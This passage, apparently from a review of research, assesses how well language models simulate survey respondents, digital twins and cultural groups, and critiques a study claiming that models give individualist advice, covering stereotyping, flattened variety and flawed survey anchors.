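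These were all small models. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments that told people how many of their fellow citizens supported climate action. One had 4,003 American participants, and the other had 3,361 participants in 11 countries, with the materials in their own languages. The researchers had set four tests of whether the simulated effects on people's intentions were close enough to the human ones. Sonnet passed three, but the human effects were so small that a guess of "no effect" would have passed all four.

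The simulation did worse where people reacted more strongly. The information changed participants' beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but it changed the simulated beliefs by only 0.065. Sonnet did reproduce one finer pattern, in which people who had most underestimated the support for climate action changed their beliefs most. The newer model, Sonnet, thus gets the direction of the effect right, as GPT-3.5 often did, but it underestimates the size, whereas GPT-3.5 overestimated it. A charity that tested its message on Sonnet might drop it as ineffective, while GPT-3.5 might have led it to expect a large effect.

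### Red tape in Germany, China and Hong Kong

A ministry might also want to try out a procedure on simulated citizens before imposing it on real ones. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea against laboratory experiments in Germany, Beijing and Hong Kong, each with 120 to 150 participants. In the scenario, participants learn that they will receive extra money for taking part. Some get it straight away, while others have to wait at least 30 days and fill in their personal details again. A webcam recorded their faces, and software inferred their emotions.

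Ni and colleagues created 200 simulated citizens for each place with each of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The personas had jobs, families, political opinions and scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, and the prompts were in German, Chinese or, for Hong Kong, English. For comparison, the researchers also ran the models in English with no persona. Each model gave a probability for every emotion, and the researchers compared its three strongest emotions with the three strongest in the human data:

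overlap = number of emotions on both lists / number of emotions on either list

Identical lists score 1, lists that share two emotions score 2/4 = 0.5, and lists that share one score 1/5 = 0.2.

In Germany, people's strongest emotions were anger, frustration and confusion, and both GPT models matched all three. In mainland China they were fear, surprise and anger. No model with a cultural persona scored above 0.20 there, and none had fear in its top three. In Hong Kong, red tape changed people's expressions so little that there was no clear top three to match. The error for China would matter in practice, because an official who expects irritation will try to speed things up, but frightened people may need reassurance first.

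The German result is weak evidence of cultural knowledge. Without any persona, GPT-4o also scored 1.00 for Germany and GPT-5 scored 0.93. The simplest explanation is that these models usually react to bureaucracy the way Germans do. Adding cultural details didn't improve the scores for China either, and Gemini's fell from 0.42 to 0.10.

A second measure, the number of emotions that red tape reliably changed, is harder to trust. With cultural personas, Gemini got the best possible score for Hong Kong, where people hardly reacted. But its score for Germany, where people reacted most, means that red tape reliably changed none of its simulated emotions there either. It matched Hong Kong because it didn't react in either place. For mainland China, Ni and colleagues set the target halfway between the models' own average results for Germany and Hong Kong, so the score doesn't measure agreement with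 people there.

The study uses only one scenario, and it compares facial expressions with probabilities that a model wrote. People can be annoyed without showing it, and how much they show may itself depend on culture. In the paper's appendix, the sample prompt for Hong Kong has the same cultural scores as the one for Beijing, includes praise for the Beijing Winter Olympics and has the persona apply for a passport in Beijing. If the experiment used prompts like this, its Hong Kong results are weak evidence about people there.

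### Pride, guilt and friendliness

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) had a better benchmark, because people and models answered the same questions on the same scale. The human data came from 598 Mexican, Chilean and white American adults, who rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express various emotions in four situations, such as doing well in an exam or hearing bad news about their family.

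The study distinguished two kinds of social emotion. Engaging emotions, such as friendliness, closeness, guilt and shame, tie a person to others. Disengaging emotions, such as pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration, assert the person's independence. The Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the white Americans did the reverse.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the questions to six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and collected 190 answers to each prompt. All six gave every group stronger engaging emotions than disengaging ones. This pattern was accurate for the Latin Americans but not for the white Americans, whom models might be expected to know best. Models whose answers resemble American opinions can evidently still misjudge how Americans express emotion. The researchers suspect that tuning rewards assistants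 for warmth, which would make every persona friendlier, but they didn't test this.

The models also had trouble reproducing differences between the groups. The Latin Americans were more expressive overall, but only Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 reproduced this, and three models reversed it. Switching the Mexican and Chilean prompts from Spanish to English improved the overall match for all six models. This agrees with Kwok and colleagues' findings, but is more surprising here because Spanish is so common online.

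The question format also affected the results. When the researchers asked directly which of two people would be more expressive, four models chose the Latin American more than half the time. Qwen, which had got this right when giving ratings, chose the Latin American only 2.4% of the time. A client who sees results from only one format could easily misjudge whether a model understands a cultural difference.

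The simulated answers also varied too little. To measure this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the effective number of points on the scale that each group used:

N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of answers at each point. N is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 6 if the answers are spread evenly over the scale. For the white Americans, N was 4.94 among the real participants and 2.79 on average in the models. For Mexicans and Chileans, it was 5.26 among the real participants and about 3.3 in the models. So the models flattened the Americans' answers most. Adding randomness made little difference to most models. It made Qwen's answers more varied, but they matched the human patterns less well.

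### Conversations between cultures

In a conversation, each person reacts to the other, so errors in a simulation could build up. Researchers could test this by pairing simulated people from two cultures and comparing them with real pairs from the same cultures. Such comparisons are very rare, and the closest studies all lack some part of the test.

Economic games are the simplest case. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, had GPT-3.5 play them as members of six small-scale societies, such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay, using profiles compiled from web searches. One of the games was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The simulated Machiguenga and Tsimané, whose real counterparts cooperate mainly within the family, were more self-interested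 than the simulated Aché, which fits what anthropologists have observed. But the simulated players refused offers more often than real people did.

González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that their profiles may reflect these societies' growing contact with markets. That could be true, but it explains the mismatch after the fact. They say the ideal test would be to simulate a society before anyone runs the games there. All the players in each game came from the same society, so the study doesn't show how strangers from different cultures deal with each other.

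In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) simulated conversations between people from different cultures. They built 1,238 personas from World Values Survey participants in eight cultural regions and placed each one on the two dimensions of the cultural map. The personas held 3,895 conversations about subjects such as water limits for farmers, the retirement age and remote work. They then used another model to judge which values each persona had expressed.

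Most of the errors were there from the start, although the researchers had expected that values might drift as the conversations went on. In the first two conversations, only 44% of GPT-4o's personas, 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 32% of the small Gemma 4 model's clearly expressed the values they had been given. Later drift affected 2% to 6% of them. The percentages are rough because they depend on a model's judgement of what someone's values are.

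In a smaller test with 82 personas, removing the demographic details raised the figure to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. This suggests that the models inferred a persona's values from those details even when the prompt stated the values. A Nigerian farmer with unusually secular views might then argue like the model's stereotype of a Nigerian farmer. Personas with middling values made up about 20% of the total at the start but only 7% to 13% of the final positions. Many of them moved towards traditional and survival values, perhaps because so many of the topics concerned work and money.

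Atif and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with a collection of human conversations on similar subjects. They measured how much people resembled each other in style and content, but the collection didn't include matching pairs from the same cultures. The study can therefore show that the personas failed to express their assigned values, but not how real people with those values would talk to each other.

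In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 items from American classified advertisements, in English and in Korean. The copies reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. When the buyer had no special instructions, the rates were 25.0% and 73.6%. Opening offers were nearly the same in both languages, but sellers then conceded more in Korean.

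Eom and Khandwekar warn against reading this as evidence that Koreans are more accommodating, because their study had no human negotiators and used a translated American marketplace. The instructions changed language along with the conversation, so the Korean word for "headstrong" may be a weaker instruction. The result is still a warning for companies that let a model bargain for their customers, since the language a customer chooses could change the deal they get.

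Some studies compare simulated conversations with real ones, but not across cultures. *Wiki-Talkie* (Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well personas could continue real discussions between Wikipedia editors in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. It found only small differences between the languages, which is encouraging, but all five are closely related European languages, and Wikipedia editors are an unusual group of people.

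Better human data already exist in *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of thousands of role-played disputes between a buyer and a seller, with participants from over 75 countries. Hale and colleagues found cultural differences in how people expressed emotion. Two later studies, *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) and *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), compared models with 248 of these disputes but matched the simulated people to the real ones by personality. Matching them by country as well would show whether a model reproduces the cultural differences in anger found in *KODIS*.

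## Simulated Americans, and the groups they misportray

Simulation should work best in the United States, because pollsters question Americans constantly, the poll results end up in training data, and researchers have had the money to interview people at length. The most impressive simulation results do come from there. American surveys are also large enough to divide by party, race and education, so researchers can see which groups a simulation gets wrong.

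### Twins built from two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults and had an AI interviewer talk to each of them for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script from an existing sociological project, starting with the person's life story, and made up its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

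The researchers built several simulations of each person, giving the model different information each time. The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and a later revision uses Claude Opus 5.5. To stop the model from copying answers, which had spoilt Wang's first profiles in the European test, they dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview. The results for the rest were as follows:

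| Basis of the prediction | GSS answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts were only about one point better than always guessing the most common answer. This suggests that small size was only part of the reason Wang's models learned almost nothing about individuals from their profiles.

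The interviews contained explicit answers to about one GSS question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews shorter than two hours may be enough, because removing a random 80% of the transcript still left accuracy at 67.1% and kept about three quarters of the gain over demographic facts.

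Decision trees trained on other participants' answers scored 72.6% when given each person's demographics and the rest of their survey, about the same as the best twins. The twins, like the models in the Taiwanese study, did not need this training.

### What "85%" and "90%" mean

The 2024 version of the study became known for the claim that its digital twins were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, points out that this is not the share of answers the twins got right. It is a ratio:

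normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves two weeks later

In that version, the twins gave the same answer as the person about 69% of the time, and people repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85%. The adjustment is reasonable, since a twin can't be expected to predict an answer that the person might change within two weeks. In the newer figures, the ratio is about 87% for interviews alone and 92% for interviews combined with survey answers.

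These ratios sound better than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer already has a normalised accuracy of 59.3/79.5, or about 75%, without any information about the individual. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 75% to 100%. The best twins cover about two thirds of that range, the interview-only twins about half, and demographic simulations, at 76%, almost none.

A twin can be wrong about a conviction the person has held for decades and still match an answer they gave on a whim. The 92% figure also doesn't show whether the errors fall on settled opinions or on answers people were unsure of, so a client who wants to know needs the errors for each question.

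*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier et al., 2025), the consumer study behind the "90%" figure, used a different kind of benchmark. It drew on 57 surveys on personal care products from Colgate-Palmolive, with 9,300 human responses in all. Each survey asked how likely people were to buy a product, on a scale from 1 to 5. Models that had to reply with a number gave an unrealistic spread of answers, so the researchers had them write short reactions instead. A second program then measured how close in meaning each reaction was to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and converted the similarities into a probability for each rating.

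The 90% is a ratio of two correlations. The researchers correlated the products' average simulated ratings with their average human ratings, then divided the result by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. If the halves correlated at 0.80, a simulation that correlated with people at 0.72 would score 90%. The paper calls the correlation between halves test-retest reliability, but nobody answered twice. Because the measure uses average ratings, it shows how well the simulation ranks products, not how well it predicts individual customers.

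That may be all a company needs if it has fifty ideas for a toothpaste and money to test ten. The risk falls on customers whose tastes differ from the average. Maier and colleagues found that their simulated consumers reproduced differences by age and income better than those by gender and region. If a company drops an idea because the simulated average is low, it may never learn that the product would have sold well to one of those groups.

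### What the interviews didn't fix

The interview twins were much worse at predicting what people do with money. In one economic game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger; others test trust and cooperation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with both interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, no better than the demographic simulations at 0.27 or predicting the average choice for everybody at 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The twins played too much like someone maximising their earnings, and knowing a person's life story did not change that. A charity could therefore use such twins to learn what its donors believe and still misjudge who will give.

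The twins also exaggerated the effects found in experiments. The best twins overestimated them by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for simulations based on demographics. They got the order of the five effects nearly right, with a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments is very few. The overestimates matter most to researchers who use a simulation to plan a study. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expects an effect 4.9 times too large will recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required and will probably fail to detect the effect.

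In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025) tested twins based on people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.2 on average. Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with Park and colleagues' results. The GSS covers politics, religion and family, which are close to the topics of an interview or an earlier survey. The outcomes in the other study included attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, which are further from the information the twins were based on.

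One of the distortions Peng and colleagues described is a failure to individuate, in which a twin resembles the model's generic answer more than it resembles the person it simulates. Park and colleagues checked for this by also running the model with no information about the person, which produces its default American. Demographic simulations agreed with this generic respondent 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Twins with interviews and survey answers were closer to the real person, agreeing with them 73% of the time and with the generic respondent 64% of the time.

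Richer information also made accuracy more equal across some groups. The gap in GSS accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, and the gap by political ideology fell from 7.9 to 5.2. Some of the remaining ideology gap comes from the participants themselves, because people of different ideologies also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers. However, the interview-only twins had a larger gap by race than the demographic simulations did, and the combined twins had a larger gap by religious attendance.

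The education result offers limited reassurance because only 2.3% of participants (about 24 people) had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. All the interviews were in English, so the study can't show whether two-hour interviews would produce equally good twins of people in Lagos or Lima. Four of the researchers have a financial interest in Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and another co-founded a similar company, though they collected the data before either company existed.

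### The tests by Pew and Verasight

Few clients will pay for a two-hour interview with everyone they want to simulate, so the usual commercial product relies on a profile. Two organisations that run polls have tested such profiles against their own surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report by Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), compared digital twins with high-quality polls of the American public. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the report, reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal. Pew is a non-profit, but its reputation rests on interviewing people, which it regards as essential to measuring opinion.

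Verasight, the other organisation, sells surveys of real people and has an obvious interest in the failure of a cheaper rival. In its first test, it gave GPT-4o-mini the demographic traits and party of 1,500 of its own respondents and had the model predict their answers. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, published in January 2026, the simulated totals in that test were within 4 points of the real ones on common political questions, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Part of the 30-point error must be noise, because the smallest subgroups contain few real people.

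In the firm's test of digital twins, accuracy depended heavily on whether a question was familiar. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the twins came within 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump, about which pollsters have published thousands of results, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer questions. A client who tests a vendor on presidential approval will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new questions, which are the ones people commission surveys to ask.

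Verasight also compared forecasts from simulated and real polls in 14 Senate races in 2026. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error in the margin between the two parties of 8.3 points for the simulated data and 6.4 for polling averages on the same day. This test is fairer than most because the results could not have been in any model's training data. But the gap is too small to settle much, especially with only 14 races. An average of many polls is also harder to beat than the single survey a client would normally buy.

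Errors for groups are more troubling than errors in the totals, because a correct total can hide them. In the twin test, Verasight found an error of 6.6 points for the whole sample, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The overall error was smaller because overestimates in one party cancelled out underestimates in another.

These figures and Pew's disagree on which party models simulate less accurately, so the poor simulation of Republicans may not be a general rule. In a Q&A from May 2026, the Pew Research Center had already warned that AI estimates represent Republican views less well. A general lean to the left in the models could have caused Pew's result. But Park and colleagues looked for such a lean in Claude Opus 5.5 on 92 politically charged questions and found almost none, with demographic simulations shifted towards liberal answers by only 0.03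 standard deviations. Errors that cancel out, such as making Republicans too conservative and Democrats too liberal, could still produce an average that small.

That second pattern is a stereotype rather than a lean, and it could explain the results for both groups. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models rely heavily on partisan stereotypes and do much worse for less common combinations, such as Black Republicans. A model that has learned that Black Americans mostly vote Democratic may give a Black respondent all the opinions it associates with Democrats, including ones many Black Democrats don't share. The technology news site Futurism reported that in Verasight's first test, GPT-4o-mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 percentage points.

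The simulation misdescribes Black voters who approve of Trump or are undecided. A Republican campaign that believed it would not talk to these voters, and a Democratic one would assume it already had their votes. Vendors present the ability to simulate this group as a selling point. Kennedy and colleagues note that researchers and journalists had expected simulation to be most useful for people who are hard to reach, but it simulated those people worst.

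They also found that giving a model the same facts about the same people in a different order could change its estimates for the whole public by ten points or more. This should make readers cautious about exact figures, including Verasight's.

### Descriptions by outsiders

Stereotypes can also come from the training text. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, note that people rarely state their identity when they write. A blind woman who posts about immigration has no reason to mention that she is blind, and text that does contain the words "a blind woman" is often written by someone else. A model told to answer as a blind woman therefore draws on text that mentions blind women, much of it by outsiders, and has little way to identify what blind women wrote about other subjects.

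To test this, the researchers collected free-text answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities defined by traits such as race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, while others from outside the group wrote what they thought a member would say. The researchers compared both sets with answers from four models, including GPT-4. For several of the identities, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers.

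This is misportrayal, and it can occur even when the average opinion is right. A simulated blind respondent might give a typical view on immigration but cite her blindness as the reason, which a real blind respondent would seldom do. The harm is clearest in product design. A company that tests a banking app on simulated blind users will hear what sighted people imagine blind people find difficult about banking, and it may fix those problems but miss the ones blind customers actually have.

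Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found flattening. They trace it to training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the most likely next text, so the model favors the common view of a group over rarer ones. The researchers object to flattening for moral as well as statistical reasons. Other people have long spoken for groups such as women and Black Americans and treated their members as if they were all alike, and simulated respondents do the same.

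Surveys of real people often underrepresent poor people and ethnic minorities, which raises the question of whether a bad simulation is better than no information. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tests this directly by comparing three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to technology. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the average answer of the whole survey, so a researcher who knew only that average would have done better, in these surveys, to use it for every group than to ask a model how the groups differed.

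The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions they erased real differences in access to services and other everyday experience. This could do serious damage if the simulations guide public policy. Suppose poorer residents of a city find it much harder than others to see a doctor. If the simulated residents all report similar access, the health department will see no gap and may put its new clinic somewhere else. It won't be able to detect the mistake from the simulated data.

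### Wider gaps between groups and less variety within them

Flattening makes simulated people too similar, while Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups. Both errors can arise when a model gives each persona the answer that is most likely for people of that description.

Consider two yes-or-no questions put to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The figures are hypothetical:

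| | Democrats saying yes | Republicans saying yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, real people | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| First question, simulated | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Second question, real people | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Second question, simulated | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

On the first question, the simulation removes all disagreement within each party and more than doubles the gap between them, though the overall share saying yes is still exactly right, at half. On the second question, the majority is on the same side in both parties, so the gap disappears and the answer looks unanimous. Whether a model exaggerates or erases a difference would then depend on whether the groups' majorities agree. This fits Ratto's finding that the effect varied by topic and Pew's report of exaggerated gaps alongside nearly universal answers. Real models are less extreme, and neither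 study tested this explanation directly.

The measurements by Park and colleagues show both effects in the same data. Answers from the demographic simulations had only 70% of the real spread, and the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.57 among the simulated people, compared with 0.26 among the real ones. The narrower spread alone would raise the correlation, because differences between liberals and conservatives would make up a larger share of the remaining variation, but only to about 0.26/0.70 = 0.37. To reach 0.57, the simulated attitudes must also change about one and a half times as steeply from left to right as real ones do. (This is a rough calculation from averages, and it assumes that ideology is equally spread in both sets.) With interviews and survey answers added, the spread rose to 87% of the real one and the correlation fell to 0.38, so these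 simulations were better on both measures but still too partisan.

Simulated people's opinions on different subjects were also too closely tied, so knowing one of their views made the rest far too easy to guess. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, proposed measuring this by how much of the variation in people's attitudes a single scale can capture. They compared 28 models with the 2024 GSS on 52 attitudes. When Park and colleagues applied the measure to their own data, one scale captured 14% of the variation among real participants and 43% among the demographic simulations.

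Models don't all make the same errors. Verasight's twins pulled groups towards an even split, which narrowed the gaps between them, so a client can't assume that the real gap between two groups is smaller than the simulated one. Park and colleagues report that the older GPT-4o showed little loss of variety. Ratto found that models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model may make another worse.

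Simulated electorates usually show wide gaps between the parties and little variety within them, which is especially bad for a campaign. A campaign most needs to find voters who disagree with their own party on something, such as a Republican who wants higher taxes on the rich or a churchgoing Democrat who opposes abortion. A simulated electorate contains too few of them. The campaign would conclude that hardly anyone on the other side is open to persuasion, and would spend its money on turning out its own supporters instead.

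## Advice on marriage, family and work in ten countries

Bad advice from a model can directly harm the person who receives it, unlike a bad simulation, which misinforms a client about other people. In April 2026 the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata published a test of models' advice, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, and concluded that three leading models push users all over the world towards individualism. The models' answers probably do lean towards individualism, but most of the differences between countries in the study come from the survey figures it used for comparison, and those figures have serious faults.

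### Ten dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata wrote ten requests for advice, each ending with "What should I do?", and sent them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of nine countries, each request had three versions: in English with a sentence such as "I am from India", in the country's own language with that sentence, and in that language without it. English requests that named no country represented the United States. The models gave 840 answers in total.

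In one dilemma, the writer's family wants them to marry someone educated, financially stable and from a respected family. The writer feels no emotional connection to this person. The relatives say that feelings grow after commitment, and they have already begun making plans. On this and the other relationship dilemmas, the models stressed personal choice, using phrases such as "follow your heart" and "you are not obligated to stay".

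In another dilemma, an employee is certain that a manager's decision will harm a project. In this workplace, openly objecting to someone senior is considered disrespectful and can damage a career, and colleagues advise keeping quiet. Here the models tended to recommend caution and deference.

Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. He then put answers from the WVS on the same scale to get an anchor, the score that local values would predict for each country and dilemma:

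gap = advice score − survey anchor

On average, the advice scored 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The paper highlights Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82). Japan (−0.43) was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the anchor. The dilemma with the largest gap, also +1.85, was about a newly married woman whose husband expects her to give up her career. The dilemma about the manager was the clear exception, at −0.26.

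Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models' advice conflicts most with local values in the societies furthest from Western individualism. He attributes the Japanese result to an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

### The same advice with three different gaps

The gap between the advice's score and a country's anchor can be large because either one is unusual. The paper's overall anchor is 2.08 for India and 4.07 for Japan, so perfectly balanced advice, which scores 3, would have counted as 0.92 too individualist in India and 1.07 too collectivist in Japan.

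The paper's tables make it possible to separate the two parts. The anchors below are averages over the ten dilemmas and differ slightly from the overall anchors because some survey questions are used for two or three dilemmas.

| Country | Survey anchor | Advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.85 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.15 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 |
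| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.54 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.68 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

(The paper states the gaps for Nigeria, India, Germany and Japan. The others follow from its tables, with small rounding differences.)

Users in China, Mexico and Japan got almost equally individualist advice, scoring 3.65, 3.69 and 3.68, but the gaps for these countries are +1.15, +0.17 and −0.43. The advice for Japan leaned towards individualism, as it did nearly everywhere, and counts as a reversal only because Japan's anchor is so high.

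Across the ten countries, the gap correlates at −0.85 with the anchor, which alone accounts for about 73% of the variation in the gaps, and at only 0.13 with the advice score. If the models had given everyone advice scoring 3.81, the average, the gap would have been +1.76 for Nigeria and −0.30 for Japan, close to the reported figures.

The models adapted their advice to India more than to any other country, which is the opposite of the paper's reason for singling India out. Their advice there was almost exactly balanced. If they had given the same advice in every country, India's gap would have been +1.59, about twice the actual one. China and Russia, which the paper doesn't single out, both have larger gaps.

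This alone does not refute the charge of cultural bias. A critic would object to a model that gives the same advice to societies with different values, and such a model would produce gaps that follow the anchors. Whether the charge holds then depends on whether the anchors measure the values that matter to the dilemmas.

### What the anchors measure

The paper's appendix gives the number of the World Values Survey (WVS) question behind each anchor, along with a label for its subject. Four of the five labels don't match the questions listed under those numbers in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network.

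| Dilemmas | Label in the paper | Subject of the WVS question |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a degree the parents chose; objecting to a manager; questioning a doctor | Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
| A wife's career | Gender (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| An arranged marriage; an unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
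| An eldest child moving abroad; reporting a relative's wrongdoing | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives |
| Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event for work | Religion (Q6) | The importance of religion in life |

The wrong questions produce strange anchors. On whether a wife should keep her career, Germany scores 2.09 and Nigeria 2.40, which makes Germany the more traditional of the two. Mexico has the highest possible anchor, 5.00, for questioning a doctor, apparently because Mexicans have little confidence in their government. Even the correctly labelled question sometimes fits the topic poorly. China's anchor for seeing a therapist against the family's wishes is 4.99 because people there attach little importance to religion.

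The paper's values suggest that it used the wrong questions, though it may only have misprinted the question numbers. The WVS asks whether divorce is justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10. Germans average about 7.4 and Americans about 6.6, according to the counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). On the paper's scale these averages would be 3.8 and 3.5, but its "divorce" anchors for the two countries are 2.35 and 2.10. Using the real divorce question would have cut both countries' gaps on both marriage dilemmas by about 1.4 to 1.5 points.

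There is also a problem with the conversion to a common scale. The paper's formula is:

anchor = 1 + 4 × (country average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Japan's "divorce" anchor is 5.00, which the formula gives only if every Japanese participant called greater respect for authority a bad thing. In IHSN's counts, 81% did, which gives an anchor of about 4.6. For American confidence in the government, the paper's value is 4.10, but the formula gives about 3.6 on IHSN's counts. The values seem to have been rescaled between the lowest- and highest-scoring countries instead of between the ends of the answer scale.

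If that is what happened, an anchor of 3 means "in the middle among countries" and has nothing to do with balanced advice. Subtracting the anchor from the advice score would then mean subtracting a country's relative position from a score on a fixed scale. The average anchor would also tend to fall near 3 whatever people believed, so the headline gap of +0.76 would mostly reflect the advice score of 3.81, which is 0.81 above balanced.

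The paper checks the Japanese reversal by leaving out three dilemmas about marriage and gender, which widens the gap slightly to −0.48. This check is not very informative, because Japan's anchors on the remaining seven dilemmas still average 4.00. Balanced advice would have produced an even larger gap of −1.00.

### Attitudes and advice

Better questions were available, such as the World Values Survey's question on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is close to the dilemma of the eldest child who has an offer abroad. But even a well-chosen question measures an attitude, and people's attitudes don't translate directly into the advice they give. Someone may think that divorce is always justifiable and still tell a friend with small children to wait a year.

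The dilemmas also describe people who already know what they want. The student hates the degree and feels "suffocated every day"; the wife does not want to give up her career; the person with severe anxiety feels they need help, and a doctor has recommended a therapist. A survey average describes the whole public, and most people are not in such a position. Even in a strongly family-minded country, an aunt might well tell an anxious nephew to see the therapist, and the study would presumably count her advice as individualist.

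A fairer benchmark would be the advice that people in each country give on the same dilemmas, which the ten-country study did not collect. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) did compare models' advice with people's, though only in English and on one forum. For each of 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice community, it compared the most popular substantial comment with answers from four fairly small or cheap models, including GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek v3.2.

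The wording of the comments favoured leaving over staying more than the models' did, scoring 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.20 to 0.40 for the models. On 153 posts where commenters overwhelmingly favoured leaving, many of them about control or infidelity, the comments scored 0.87 and the models 0.34 to 0.57. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter told her to start making an exit plan, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and couples counselling.

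Compared with these commenters, the models appear to favor the individual too little. Van Nuenen chose the forum because its voting system rewards blunt and certain verdicts, so it is not a standard for good advice. Still, the comparison shows that whether a model counts as too individualist depends heavily on whom it is compared with.

### What is left of the result

These objections don't apply to the advice scores, which don't depend on the anchors. Two language models judged the advice, and their scores agreed only moderately. The correlation was 0.575, so each judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The judges saw the answer and the user's country but not the dilemma, and no human scored any of the advice. Jeripity Venkata worries that the judges share the tested models' individualism and so inflate the scores. The bias could also lower the scores,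 because a judge that treats individualist advice as normal may rate it as balanced.

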